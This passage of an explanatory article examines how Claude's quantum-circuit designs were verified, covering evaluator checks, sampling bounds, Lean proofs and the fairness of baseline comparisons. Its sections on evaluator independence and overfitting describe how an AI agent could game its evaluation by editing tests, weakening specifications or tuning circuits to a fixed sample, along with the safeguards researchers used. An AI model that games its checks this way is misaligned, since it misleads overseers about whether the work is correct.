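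The linearity argument covers only inputs on which the circuit is correct. The 1/√x circuit doesn't have to handle x = 0, which would put two electrons in the same place, so the surrounding algorithm must ensure that x is never 0. Tasks such as 256-bit point addition have far too many inputs to test them all, so the evaluator tests a random sample.

### Output, phase and ancillas

林 reports that at the end of each run of the elliptic-curve task, the evaluator checks the coordinates of the answer, the phase, and whether every ancilla is back at 0. Google's verifier applies the same tests to its own benchmarks.

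The evaluator compares the circuit's output with the correct answer, which it gets from an ordinary program called the reference function. This program is usually easy to write because it doesn't have to meet a quantum circuit's constraints. The evaluator also checks the input registers that the circuit is supposed to leave unchanged.

A toy task shows why a circuit has to pass all three checks. The circuit must write a AND b into r, which starts at 0, and may use one ancilla s. A single Toffoli gate is a correct solution. Each of the other circuits in this table fails exactly one check:

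| Circuit | Final r | Final sign | Final s | Failed check | Readout of a in the test below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toffoli from a and b to r | a AND b | + | 0 | None | Always 0 |
| No gates | 0 | + | 0 | Output | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Toffoli from a and b to r, then CZ on a and b | a AND b | − if a = b = 1 | 0 | Phase | Always 1 |
| Toffoli from a and b to s, then CNOT from s to r | a AND b | + | a AND b | Ancilla | 0 or 1, equally likely |

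The last column comes from a short quantum algorithm. Qubit b starts as 1, and qubit a starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The algorithm runs the circuit, clears r with a correct Toffoli gate, applies a Hadamard gate to a, and then measures a. Computing r and clearing it should have no net effect, so the result should be 0 every time.

The circuit with no gates is right on three of the four inputs, leaves no leftover values and has a combined cost of zero, so a search with a weak output check might well return it. In the short algorithm, r is 0 when it should equal a, so the Toffoli gate meant to clear r instead copies a into it. This entangles the two and makes the readout random.

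Adding the CZ gate does not change any bit, but it turns the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 in qubit a into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The final Hadamard gate turns this into |1⟩, so the algorithm always gives the wrong answer. The mistake would disappear if the algorithm cleared r by running the same faulty circuit backwards, because the two minus signs would cancel. Someone using the circuit as a component could not rely on this cancellation.

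In the last circuit, s still holds a AND b, which does the same damage as the leftover comparison in the earlier example.

A circuit that uses the R instruction to reset s to 0 at the end, without uncomputing it, passes the ancilla check but fails the phase check in about half of the runs in which s was 1. Google's simulator guards against this shortcut by flipping the stored sign at random whenever R, which is meant for qubits already at 0, acts on a qubit that holds 1. The random flip is also physically accurate, because discarding an entangled qubit affects the remaining qubits exactly as a random sign on the terms with s = 1 would.

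In some tasks, the circuit's answer is a phase. Google's 1/√x circuit has to leave x unchanged and multiply each term by e^(2πi/√x), with a relative error in the angle of at most one part in 2²⁴. In the Reed–Solomon benchmark, the surrounding algorithm measures and clears the error symbols before the circuit runs, which leaves random-looking signs on the terms. The circuit must work out which symbols were wrong, apply signs that cancel the random-looking ones, and clear all its intermediate values, so its only output is the signs it applies.

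### How the evaluator counts and reports

Once a circuit passes, its gate count depends on how conditional gates are counted. If a circuit applies a Toffoli gate only when a measurement gives 1, it uses that gate in about half of its runs. Babbush and colleagues report the average number of Toffoli gates executed over 9,024 test runs, and Google's later benchmarks also use averages. Counting every gate in the list would give a higher figure, so figures from different projects are comparable only if they use the same rule. Babbush and colleagues also include CCZ gates in their Toffoli count. Adding a Hadamard gate before and after a CCZ, on one of its qubits, turns it into a Toffoli gate, and both gates need the same magic state.

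To count qubits, a program has to track which ancillas are free at each moment. Google's circuit-building software does this by letting each subroutine request scratch qubits and release them for reuse when it finishes. If the software adds a new qubit only when none is free, the number of qubits in the finished circuit equals the peak number in use at once. The rule for resets also matters here, because without it, releasing ancillas that still hold values could lower the count.

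Because the three checks are separate, the errors listed for a failed circuit can help a designer guess the cause. A sign that is wrong on every run of an input suggests a misplaced phase gate. If the sign is wrong on only half of the runs, the likelier cause is a missing correction after a measurement or an ancilla reset too early. Google's software can also chart where a circuit uses its Toffoli gates and qubits, which helps designers find the parts worth redesigning.

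### What "independent" means

The preprint's abstract describes the evaluator as "independent". 林 explains that this means separate from the model that proposes the circuits.

That separation is important because, if a model could edit the test, changing it might be easier than improving the circuit. Shirobokov and colleagues guarded against this in their own project. The agents could change files in their workspace, so they could have weakened the statement they were supposed to prove or altered a definition. An external program compares every submission with a fixed copy of the original problem to catch such changes.

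However, as 林 notes, an "OK" in the published results means that a circuit passed the study authors' own tool, under rules they wrote. If the reference function rounded a number incorrectly, or the simulator handled a gate wrongly, every circuit that depended on it could pass by mistake. Anyone can rerun the public code, which would expose a misreported result but would repeat any error caused by a bug. A simulator written by someone else from the task descriptions would be a stronger test.

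Babbush and colleagues wanted to keep their elliptic-curve circuits secret, so they published a cryptographic proof that a particular simulator had run a hidden circuit on 9,024 inputs and found no errors. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the circuit, but they still have to read the simulator's public source code to decide whether passing its tests means that the circuit works.

### Designs that the gate set rules out

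The restriction excludes any design that creates a superposition partway through a calculation, except in the measurement step that clears an ancilla. One example is Thomas Draper's adder from 2000, which applies a quantum Fourier transform to one of the numbers, adds the other by rotating phases, and transforms back. It has no carries, so it needs no ancillas to hold them. The finished circuit maps one bit string to another like any other adder, but partway through, the state is a superposition of 2ⁿ terms. The evaluator's simulator stores only one string, so it could not have checked the circuit. Draper's adder might not have scored well anyway, because it uses many fine rotations, which need magic states of their own.

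Shirobokov and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much the restriction can worsen a circuit. Their agents first searched for an arcsine circuit using only kickmix gates, which allowed checks within seconds. This lowered the product of qubits and T gates from more than 108 million in the published baseline to 415,000. The researchers then lifted the restriction and had the agents prove their circuits correct in Lean. With the larger gate set, the agents found a way to look up coefficients with 33 percent fewer gates, and the product fell by another 11 percent, to 370,000.

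For arcsine, the restricted search had already reduced the resources required by a factor of at least 260, and allowing the excluded gates reduced them modestly further. Most of what Gu and colleagues asked Claude to compute were also ordinary numerical functions, so a similar pattern is plausible for their tasks, though one example can't establish it.

The restriction matters much more for algorithms that depend on interference throughout. In the fusion simulation by Shirobokov and colleagues, the largest saving came from using a quantum Fourier transform to switch between describing the electrons by momentum and by position. A kickmix circuit cannot perform this transform, and the team relied on formal proof for that problem from the start. In Google's chemistry benchmark, the verifier tests the kickmix subroutine directly, while the designers use formulas to estimate the resources needed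 for steps outside the gate set, such as preparing an arbitrary superposition.

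## How much do the tests and proofs establish?

Gu and colleagues relied mainly on tests rather than proofs, and for some tasks they accepted circuits that give a wrong result on a small share of inputs. The strength of the test evidence depends on how many inputs a task has, how the evaluator chooses which inputs to try, and whether the search could adapt to those inputs.

### All inputs or a sample

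The surest test is to try every input, which would reveal any error. Google's benchmark for 1/√x is small enough for this, but each extra input bit doubles the number of cases. A function of a 25-bit number has about 34 million inputs, which a fast simulator can still run. A 256-bit elliptic curve has about 10⁷⁷ points, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 10⁶³ years.

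For large input ranges, the study's evaluator therefore tests a random sample, according to 林. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a circuit computes the right function, as passing a complete test would, but it does limit how often the circuit is likely to fail. 林's main example is point addition, and the article doesn't go through the other tasks one by one. The public repository gives the inputs, required accuracy and permitted failures for each task, so readers can look up which kind of test a particular circuit passed.

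### What 100,000 samples can show

For point addition, the evaluator runs each circuit on 100,000 sampled inputs and accepts it if at most 20 runs, or 0.02 percent, fail. A run fails if the coordinates, the phase or the ancillas are wrong. A circuit that passes can still have a true failure rate above 0.02 percent, because the sample may contain fewer bad inputs than usual.

If the true failure rate is p, the number of failures in 100,000 runs varies around 100,000p. It closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, which gives these chances of passing:

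| True failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 56% |
| 0.03% | 30 | 3.5% |
| 0.04% | 40 | about 1 in 2,700 |
| 0.05% | 50 | about 1 in 800,000 |

Suppose a circuit passes with exactly 20 failures. The 95 percent upper limit on its true failure rate is the rate at which a sample would contain 20 or fewer failures only 5 percent of the time. At that rate, the expected number of failures is about 29, so the limit is 0.029 percent. A circuit with fewer failures gets a lower limit, such as about 0.008 percent for three failures.

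Failures are still possible even when every run in a sample succeeds. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/N at 95 percent confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A sample of 100,000 runs with no failures therefore puts the limit at 0.003 percent, and a limit of one in a billion would require three billion runs with no failures.

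These limits apply to the share of inputs that fail, and a tiny share of 10⁷⁷ points is still an enormous number. They also don't show whether a circuit handles special cases that random sampling almost never picks. The usual formula for adding two points divides by the difference between their x-coordinates, so it fails when they are equal. Two random points have equal x-coordinates less than once in 10⁷⁶ tries, so a circuit that ignored this case would pass any random test anyone could run. Designers often ignore it because the attack on elliptic-curve cryptography hardly ever needs it.

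### From failed inputs to a damaged superposition

If a circuit fails on some terms in a superposition, the final state differs from the ideal one, and the failure rate limits how large the difference can be.

Take a circuit without measurements that fails on a fraction d of its inputs, and give it a superposition in which every input has the same weight. Split the ideal final state into a part G from the inputs that the circuit handles correctly and a part B from the others. The actual state has the same G, because the circuit is right on those inputs, but a different second part, B′:

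ideal = G + B, actual = G + B′

The squared length of G is 1 − d, and the squared lengths of B and B′ are both d. Reversible circuits send different inputs to outputs at right angles to each other, so G is at right angles to both B and B′. The overlap of the two states, which is 1 if they are identical, is therefore

overlap = ⟨G|G⟩ + ⟨B|B′⟩ = (1 − d) + ⟨B|B′⟩.

If the only phases are plus and minus signs, all these numbers are real. Two vectors of squared length d cannot have an inner product below −d, so the overlap is at least 1 − 2d. The overlap equals 1 − 2d when the circuit gets every bit right on the bad inputs but gets the sign wrong on all of them.

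For d = 0.029 percent, the overlap is at least 0.9994. But the probability of any later measurement result can still shift by up to about 2√d, or 3.4 percentage points, if the rest of the algorithm is as sensitive as possible to the error.

The bound depends on the inputs having equal weight. For other superpositions, d has to be the total weight on bad inputs, which can be much larger than the fraction of inputs that are bad. Suppose a function has a million inputs and a circuit gives wrong answers on 200 of them, or 0.02 percent. If the algorithm's superposition contains only those 200, every term is wrong. With sign errors, the worst case is a superposition with half its weight on bad inputs, which reduces the overlap to 0.

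Some algorithms deliberately concentrate the weight. A quantum search, for example, increases the weight of the item it is looking for. If the circuit fails on that item, the search may never find it, even if such failures are very rare in a random test.

Point addition has a milder version of this problem. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) describes two circuits for the task and a full attack that handles 16 bits at a time. After one step, the register holds at most 65,536 different points. These are a tiny fraction of the curve, so a failure rate measured over the whole curve may not apply to them. An attacker can reduce this risk by starting the sum from a new random point in each run.

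### How failures add up

The full attack multiplies points by two 256-bit numbers, which takes about 32 point additions at 16 bits at a time. Each term of the superposition passes through its own sequence of 32 points. If the points at every step are spread evenly over the curve, at most a fraction 32d of the terms fail at any step. The same derivation, applied to the whole sequence, gives an overlap of at least 1 − 64d. With d at 0.029 percent, fewer than 1 percent of the terms fail and the overlap is at least 0.98, which is tolerable for an attacker who can run the algorithm again.

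This argument works because nothing mixes the terms between additions. In algorithms that do mix them, errors from different calls can reinforce each other, so the general guarantee is weaker. Each call can move the state up to 2√d further from the ideal one, and in the worst case these distances add. At d = 0.029 percent, the guarantee is useless after about 30 calls, even if every call receives an evenly weighted superposition.

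To keep the total distance below 0.1 over 1,000 calls, d would have to be at most 2.5 in a billion. Showing this by random sampling would take about 1.2 billion runs without a failure. A circuit whose failure rate is acceptable in one algorithm can therefore be unusable in another, and this difference does not appear in its Toffoli and qubit counts.

### What a failure budget saves

A circuit's gate list is fixed, so it has to include enough steps for the slowest input it must handle. A failure budget lets the designer leave out the slowest inputs.

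Divsteps, the inversion method in the new elliptic-curve circuit, needs different numbers of rounds for different inputs. The proved worst case is 590 rounds, but Claude's circuit runs only 533, just under 10 percent fewer. 林 explains that the rare inputs that need more rounds can fall within the failure budget. If all rounds take about the same number of gates, that part of the circuit shrinks by about 10 percent too. The circuit also has fewer branch choices to recover or store.

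The Reed–Solomon decoder saves qubits by accepting rare errors, which the task's rules permit. Its calculation sometimes produces exceptional intermediate values that need their own storage. Antipov reports that Claude ran 403 million simulations and found that room for one such value is almost always enough. The circuit therefore reserves 19 qubits for it, instead of the hundreds the worst case would need. About one run in 10,000 needs more room and ends in an error.

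At that rate, 403 million runs would contain about 40,000 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 1 percent of its value. Sampling noise is therefore a minor concern. A larger one is whether the simulated inputs resemble those the decoder will receive. The optimization algorithm gives the decoder a weighted superposition of error patterns, so failures on the patterns with the most weight do the most damage.

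One way to account for failures is to count the extra attempts they cause. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), the paper on the public contest to improve point addition, does this by dividing the product of qubits and Toffoli gates by the success rate. A circuit that fails 0.02 percent of the time gets a score only 0.02 percent worse. Even if a failure in any of 32 calls ruins the whole run, the expected number of attempts rises by only about 0.6 percent, which is small compared with the reduction of nearly 10 percent in rounds. The contest's organisers estimated success rates on 50,000 pseudorandom inputs, and the adjusted scores were close to the raw ones.

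This accounting assumes that someone notices when a run has failed. An attacker who gets a wrong private key can detect the error instantly by computing the matching public key and comparing it with the real one. A chemist whose circuit returns a slightly wrong energy usually has no such test, so the same failure rate is harder to accept in chemistry.

### Did the earlier circuits have the same allowance?

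The main competing circuits for point addition are the contest's, those of Babbush and colleagues, and those in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. According to *ECDSA.Fail*, all of them accept a small error rate in return for lower resources. Babbush and colleagues' cryptographic proof covers 9,024 runs without an error. By the 3/N rule, this puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.033 percent, close to the 0.029 percent limit for a Claude circuit that only just passes. A circuit with a true failure rate of 0.02 percent would get through 9,024 runs without an error about one time in six, so the published tests can't establish which of these circuits is more reliable.

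If an earlier circuit handles every input and Claude's may fail on some, the measured gain comes partly from looser rules and partly from a better design. The effect of the looser rules varies by task. Going back to 590 rounds would make the divsteps loop about 11 percent longer, while restoring worst-case storage in the decoder would add hundreds of qubits. If the earlier decoder was exact, a fair comparison would either allow both decoders the same failure rate or give Claude's decoder worst-case storage.

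The new circuit can also face a stricter requirement than the baseline. Shirobokov and colleagues required their arcsine circuit to be accurate to 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ over the whole range, whereas the published baseline has an error of about 10⁻⁶. Their circuit is more accurate and still uses far fewer resources.

### Can a search overfit its tests?

The limits derived from sampling assume that a circuit's design doesn't depend on which inputs the evaluator sampled. A search can violate this assumption because it revises its candidates in response to the evaluator's results.

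Repeated submissions weaken the test only slightly if the evaluator draws new samples each time. A circuit with a true failure rate of 0.03 percent has a 1 in 28 chance of passing, so a search that submits 50 such circuits has more than an 80 percent chance of getting at least one through. The best-scoring designs could therefore fail slightly more often than the threshold allows. But a circuit that fails 0.1 percent of the time, five times the threshold, has less than one chance in 10²¹ of passing, so no realistic number of attempts would get it through.

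Reusing the same 100,000 inputs is riskier. A search could alter a circuit until it fails only on inputs outside the test set, and the measured failure rate would no longer be evidence of the true rate. Crichigno and Flammia mention tuned circuits from the ecdsa.fail contest as an example of this problem, so the risk applies to point addition in particular.

The standard remedy is a final test on inputs that the search did not use. 林's description of the study's testing program mentions no final sample withheld from the search, but the program is public, so outsiders can run such a test by changing the random inputs. The 935-qubit elliptic-curve circuit has about four million Toffoli gates, so 100,000 runs should take minutes at most at the speed Google reports for its own simulator. If 20 or fewer of those runs failed, the 0.029 percent limit would hold regardless of how the search had found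 the circuit.

Sharma and Lau did withhold a test from their search for financial circuits. For one type of contract, they preregistered a final check on a million simulated price paths. They wrote the program for their final tests after seeing the search scores, then froze it before running the tests. What they learned from the search could have influenced how they wrote the program, but they could not adjust it to fit the final results.

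In another setting, they counted failed and empty attempts when they calculated confidence limits for several circuits at once. On average, one in 20 separate 95 percent limits will be wrong, so a group of limits needs a correction that grows with the number of attempts. Leaving out the failures would have made the correction too small.

### Can a search exploit gaps in the rules?

Fresh inputs won't reveal an error in an evaluator's rules, because the new test uses the same rules. Crichigno and Flammia therefore validate each evaluator before any search begins. It must give the right result on a problem with a known solution, reject a set of deliberately broken solutions, and reproduce published figures where they exist.

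In one project, the researchers built an evaluator for ways of representing electrons on qubits. When they tried to reproduce published figures, they found two mistakes in their description of the electrons. It included only one of the three terms for the interaction between neighbours, and it lacked the imaginary parts of the terms that move electrons from site to site. Without this check, the agents would have worked on the wrong physical problem, and their scores would not have revealed the error.

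Crichigno and Flammia also check their tests by deliberately putting errors into the evaluator and seeing whether the tests detect them. Once the evaluator passes, they freeze it and record a cryptographic fingerprint of its code. Any later change voids all the scores.

They avoid sampling because, they argue, searches exploit it. For circuits of up to eight qubits, their evaluator can try every bit string, at most 256 of them. No one can try every input to 256-bit point addition, but if Claude's circuit-generating program also accepts small numbers, a tester could generate an 8-bit version and try every input to that. This would reveal an error in the general construction, but it could miss one specific to the full-size circuit, such as a register that is too short for 256-bit values.

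### What the study's Lean proof covers

According to 林, the Lean proof's documentation lists a worst-case limit of 590 rounds and the mathematical results that let the circuit recover earlier branches. It also states the proof does not cover the complete quantum circuit or its resource counts.

Branch recovery was a sensible part to prove because Claude's first rules had failed beyond small examples, and the later formula could have had exceptions too rare for a sample to find. The theorem rules out such exceptions, but it is only about numbers. Claude still had to turn the formula into gates, choose the length of each register and clear the ancillas, and Lean did not check that work.

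The round limit applies less directly to the finished circuit. It guarantees that 590 rounds are enough for every input, but the circuit stops after 533, so the evidence that it rarely fails comes from sampling.

| Possible mistake | Lean proof | 100,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| The recovery formula is wrong on a few rare inputs | Rules it out | Would probably miss it |
| The gates do not carry out the formula on typical inputs | Does not cover it | Would detect it |
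| The gates do not carry out the formula on a few rare inputs | Does not cover it | Would probably miss it |
| More than 0.05% of inputs need over 533 rounds | Does not cover it | Would almost certainly detect it |

The proof and the tests each cover some of what the other leaves unchecked, but both can miss a mistake in the gates that affects only rare inputs. The sampling limit also bounds the harm from such a mistake when inputs are random, but not when an algorithm concentrates its weight on a few inputs.

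The lack of a proof for the resource counts matters much less, because anyone with the circuit can repeat the count.

### Proving the whole program

In their November 2026 project at Google, Shirobokov and colleagues went further by having agents prove the correctness and resource use of complete programs in Lean. For each problem, the researchers wrote a specification with blanks for the program, its resource use and the proofs, and the agents filled in the blanks.

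The correctness theorem has three parts: the program, a condition on its starting state, and a condition that its final state must meet. To prove it, an agent works backwards from the final condition, determining what must be true before the last operation, then before the one preceding it, and so on to the first. If the starting condition guarantees what must be true before the first operation, the program is correct.

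The comparison circuit from the opening example shows how this works. Its final CNOT goes from b to the ancilla s and must leave s at 0, so s has to equal b just before it. The preceding CNOT goes from a to s, so before that gate s has to equal a + b modulo 2. The first two gates put this value in s. The argument covers all four inputs without trying any of them, and the same kind of reasoning works for registers with hundreds of bits.

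Proofs can also save gates, as the team's arcsine result shows. When the team lifted the kickmix restriction, the number of T gates fell from 4,152 to 3,698, while the circuit stayed at 100 qubits. However, writing proofs takes more work than running tests, and the team used the quick tests for as long as they could.

A theorem can also avoid the problem of concentrated superpositions. In the fusion simulation, the specification limits the error to 0.01 for every physically allowed state of the electrons, not just on average over inputs. This limit holds however the algorithm distributes the weight among those states. Over several calls, the total error is at most the sum of the individual limits.

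### What a proof cannot show

A proof guarantees only what the specification requires. Shirobokov and colleagues prevent agents from changing the specification, but a person still has to read it and decide whether it describes the intended problem. If the specification had left out part of an interaction, as Crichigno and Flammia's first draft did, Lean would still have accepted a valid proof, even though it described the wrong physics.

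A theorem also has conditions. The fusion program only has to work on states that obey the Pauli exclusion principle, under which at most two electrons can occupy the same grid point. Much of the agents' saving came from no longer allowing for three or more electrons at one point. If an earlier stage of the calculation produced a state that broke this rule, the theorem would guarantee nothing about the result.

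A proof of the resources a program uses doesn't establish how much it improves on earlier work. The published baselines have no such proofs, and for the fusion problem the team calculated the baseline by putting an earlier paper's parameters into one of its formulas. An error in that calculation would change the improvement factor of 11.8 without affecting the proof. The theorem also doesn't rule out a program that uses fewer resources.

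A Lean proof also applies only to circuits with perfect gates. It can establish that every ancilla returns to 0 in the circuit as written, but noise on a physical machine can still flip one.

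## How large were the gains, and compared with what?

Křelina's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, a Czech review of quantum-computing news, reports reductions in combined cost by factors of about 4 to more than 9,100. An average of numbers that far apart would mean little. Much of the spread probably arises because specialists had already worked hard on some of the earlier designs, while others had plenty of room for improvement.

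Seven of the eight tasks have an improvement factor. The eighth, elliptic-curve point addition, has no single baseline, so it doesn't fit on the same scale. The table covers four of the seven.

| Task | Toffoli gates | Qubits | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermitian-code decoder | About 115 times fewer (inferred below) | About 190,000 → under 2,400 | Over 9,100× in combined cost | A reference design with a very large workspace |
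| Gaussian function | Fewer | Fewer | 39× | An earlier design |
| HHL angle | Fewer | Fewer | 32× | An earlier design |
| Reed–Solomon decoder | About 5.1 million → 440,000 | Fewer | About 12× in Toffoli gates alone | A circuit that uses the extended Euclidean algorithm |

The factors of 39 and 32 and the two Reed–Solomon gate counts come from press coverage of the preprint.

The sources describe the baselines differently. Gu and colleagues call them "the state of the art", Anthropic calls them the "best published circuits", and Křelina calls them "known reference designs". Any of these phrases could mean a circuit published gate by gate, a formula from an older paper with new parameters, or a classical method that the team translated directly into gates because nobody had designed a quantum version. A tenfold gain over a carefully optimized circuit is a much stronger result than the same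 gain over a direct translation.

### The Reed–Solomon decoder

This task has the best-documented earlier work, because the speed of decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) depends on its decoder. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025), from Google Quantum AI, considers problems that would take a classical computer about 2ᴺ steps. The quantum algorithm's gate count grows only slightly faster than N if the decoder is efficient enough. Google's researchers identified the extended Euclidean algorithm as the decoder's bottleneck and designed new circuits for it.

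A small example shows why Antipov describes Claude's switch to the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm as such a good fit. The example uses arithmetic modulo 7 and a message with two wrong symbols, at the positions labelled 2 and 3, each too large by 1. The decoder works only from the syndromes, a list of numbers that would all be 0 if the message were correct. Here they are 2ʲ + 3ʲ for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives 2, 5, 13 and 35, or 2, 5, 6 and 0 modulo 7.

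When there are two errors, each syndrome after the second is a fixed combination of the two before it. In this case,

next = 5 × last + 1 × the one before.

The wrong positions are the solutions of x² = 5x + 1 modulo 7, which are 2 and 3. Finding the errors therefore comes down to finding the rule. Berlekamp–Massey reads the syndromes one at a time, predicts each from its current rule, and adjusts the rule by the size of the miss:

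| Round | Syndrome | Prediction | Miss | Rule after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 × last |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 × last |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 × last + 2 × the one before |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 × last + 1 × the one before |

Every round uses the same operations. The algorithm computes how far off the prediction was and adds a suitable multiple of an older rule to the current one. If the prediction was right, the multiple is zero, but the gates are the same. Sometimes the algorithm also saves the current rule in place of the older one, and a circuit can handle that choice with a swap controlled by one qubit. The algorithm runs one round per syndrome, whatever the errors are.

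The extended Euclidean algorithm gets the same rule by dividing polynomials. It uses the syndromes as coefficients and divides x⁴ by 6x² + 5x + 2. The quotient is 6x² + 2x + 1, and its coefficients give the rule that any syndrome, plus twice the one before it, plus six times the one before that, is 0 modulo 7. This input needed a single long division because the last syndrome was 0. Otherwise, the algorithm would usually have needed two shorter divisions. A circuit has to allow for every pattern of long and short divisions, with controls that line up polynomials whose lengths depend on the input.

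Google's circuits reduced this burden but did not remove it. The Euclidean method also has to keep track of Bézout coefficients, the multipliers that express each remainder in terms of the two starting polynomials. The 2025 design gives access to these coefficients without storing them explicitly, and it does much of the arithmetic in place instead of in fresh registers. If this design was the baseline, as seems likely, Claude's circuit beat one that specialists had published only a year earlier in a paper largely about that component.

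The number of Toffoli gates fell from 5.1 million to 440,000, a factor of 11.6, which agrees with Antipov's figure of about 12 for the most resource-intensive part of the decoder. Antipov attributes this gain to the new algorithm and later refinements together, so the change of algorithm accounts for only some of it. The qubit count also fell, partly because the circuit reserves 19 qubits for exceptional values and is allowed to fail on rare occasions. The combined reduction in gates and qubits should therefore be larger than a factor of 12, though some of it comes from allowing those failures.

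### Numerical functions

The HHL rotation has to give a qubit a weight on 1 proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the number in the other register. The angle is

θ = 2 arcsin(C/λ),

where C is a constant that keeps C/λ at or below 1. A direct translation computes a division and then an arcsine, and each stage leaves intermediate values that the circuit must clear. A designer can instead treat the whole expression as a single function of λ and approximate it directly, so the quotient never needs a register of its own.

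The choice of method can matter enormously for functions like these. Suppose a circuit has to compute the Gaussian function e^(−x²) for x between 0 and 4, with an error below about 0.0001. Anyone who has taken calculus might start with the power series:

e^(−x²) = 1 − x² + x⁴/2 − x⁶/6 + …

Near x = 4, about 50 terms are needed. Some are close to a million before they cancel, so the numbers need about 36 bits. Multiplying two n-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes roughly 2n² Toffoli gates, so 50 multiplications take about 130,000 gates.

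A table does the job with far fewer. Divide the range into 256 intervals, each 1/64 wide, and store the function's value and slope for each one. The circuit looks up both numbers, multiplies the slope by the distance into the interval, and adds the result to the value. The largest error from replacing the curve with straight segments is

(1/64)² × 2 / 8 ≈ 0.00006,

where 2 is the greatest curvature of the function. The lookup takes about 256 Toffoli gates. The multiplication takes about 160, because it involves only an 8-bit distance and a 10-bit slope, and the addition takes about 16. The total is around 430, or 300 times fewer than the power series.

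Both methods are in textbooks, and neither sketch is Claude's circuit or its baseline. The sketches show how easily a three-digit factor can arise when the baseline uses a poorly chosen method. The reported 39-fold gain for the Gaussian function would be remarkable if the baseline were a well-designed table circuit, but not if it were a power series.

Křelina reports that the gains came from new algorithmic structures, not from tidying up individual gates. One example is replacing conditional arithmetic with routing by SWAP operations, which exchange the contents of two registers. Suppose a circuit must apply a 1,000-Toffoli-gate operation to one of eight 32-bit registers, selected by a 3-bit index. A literal translation includes eight controlled copies of the operation, one per register, and uses at least 8,000 Toffoli gates.

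The other way is to move the chosen register to a fixed place. A controlled swap takes one Toffoli gate per pair of bits. Four controlled swaps of whole registers bring the chosen one into the first four places, two more bring it into the first two, and one more puts it in front. These seven swaps take 224 Toffoli gates. The circuit then applies the operation once and reverses the swaps, for a total of 1,448 gates. The saving is more than fivefold, and it grows with the number of registers and the size of the operation. An optimizer that only cancels neighbouring gates would not find this saving, because no short stretch of the original circuit has redundant gates.

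Sharma and Lau's later circuit beat Claude's by 28 percent, which would make its improvement over the original HHL baseline a factor of about 44, compared with 32 for Claude's. Claude's circuit was a large improvement on the earlier design but evidently wasn't close to the best possible one.

### The factor of 9,100

Hermitian codes are relatives of Reed–Solomon codes. A Reed–Solomon code labels each symbol with a different element of a finite number system, so a system with 16 elements allows a message of about 16 symbols. A Hermitian code labels its symbols with points on a curve. Over the same 16 elements, the curve has 64 usable points, so the message can be four times as long with symbols of the same size. A message of a given length can therefore use shorter symbols, which take fewer qubits, but decoding is more complicated because each position has two coordinates.

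According to Křelina, the qubit count for this decoder fell from about 190,000 to just under 2,400. That is a factor of about 79. Combined cost is a product, so the Toffoli count must have fallen by

9,100 / 79 ≈ 115.

Both reductions are large, but each is far below 9,100. If a machine were big enough to run either circuit and its speed depended only on the number of Toffoli gates, the new decoder would run about 115 times faster. The factor of 79 matters to someone still waiting for a machine big enough to run the decoder at all.

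The baseline was almost certainly a design that nobody had optimized for qubits. Claude's circuit holds its input and all its workspace in fewer than 2,400 qubits, so about 99 percent of the baseline's qubits were unnecessary. No one who had seriously tried to save space would have left that many.

A decoder that writes out a full system of equations and solves it by elimination needs space for a whole table of numbers. With 154 rows, 154 columns and 8-bit entries, that table takes up about 190,000 bits. A decoder that exploits the regularities in the equations may need only a couple of rows at a time, and two rows take up about 2,500 bits. The actual baseline may have used its space differently, but a gap of this size is typical between a general-purpose method and a specialized one.

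The history of the task supports the same conclusion. Andi Gu and Stephen Jordan, a physicist at Google, proposed using Hermitian codes in DQI only in 2025, so there had been little time to refine a circuit. Reed–Solomon decoding in DQI was also new, but a team at Google had already spent considerable effort on that circuit.

If a specialist had spent a few months on the Hermitian decoder and brought it down to 10,000 qubits and a tenth of the Toffoli gates, its combined cost would have fallen by a factor of 190. Claude's circuit, unchanged, would then have improved on the best earlier design by a factor of 48, in line with the gains on the numerical tasks.

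The new circuit is still valuable, judged by its own counts. It needs 2,400 logical qubits, which is comparable to published algorithms for chemistry, while a decoder that needs 190,000 is of no practical interest for the foreseeable future. The factor of 9,100 mostly measures how much room for improvement the reference design left, so it is poor evidence of how Claude compares with an expert.

### Are the comparisons like for like?

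Even with a good baseline, the two circuits have to do the same job and the counts have to follow the same rules. Rough calculations show how much each kind of mismatch could distort a factor:

| Difference between the circuits | Possible distortion |
|---|---|
| One count is in T gates and the other in Toffoli gates | About 4× |
| One count includes clearing the ancillas and the other doesn't | About 2× |
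| One count is an average over runs and the other includes every conditional gate | Up to 2× |
| One circuit multiplies 24-bit numbers and the other 16-bit numbers | 2.25× |
| One decoder handles twice as many errors | About 4× |

The last two follow from how the work grows with the size of the problem. Schoolbook multiplication takes a number of gates proportional to the square of the number of bits, so going from 16 to 24 bits multiplies the gates by (24/16)², or 2.25. Berlekamp–Massey needs twice as many rounds for twice as many errors, and each round updates a rule twice as long, so the work roughly quadruples.

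A single mismatch from this list could account for the smallest reported gain, about fourfold. To account for a factor of 32, several mismatches would have to all inflate the gain, for example a confusion of T and Toffoli gates combined with a twofold difference in decoder size and a missing clean-up. Accounting errors could not plausibly produce a factor of 9,100, so for that task the question is how good the baseline was.

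Mismatches can also make a gain look too small. 林 notes that the published counts for point addition include the reversible clean-up. If the counts for the other tasks also include it and a baseline's count does not, the new circuit's count covers more operations than the baseline's, and the true improvement is larger than reported.

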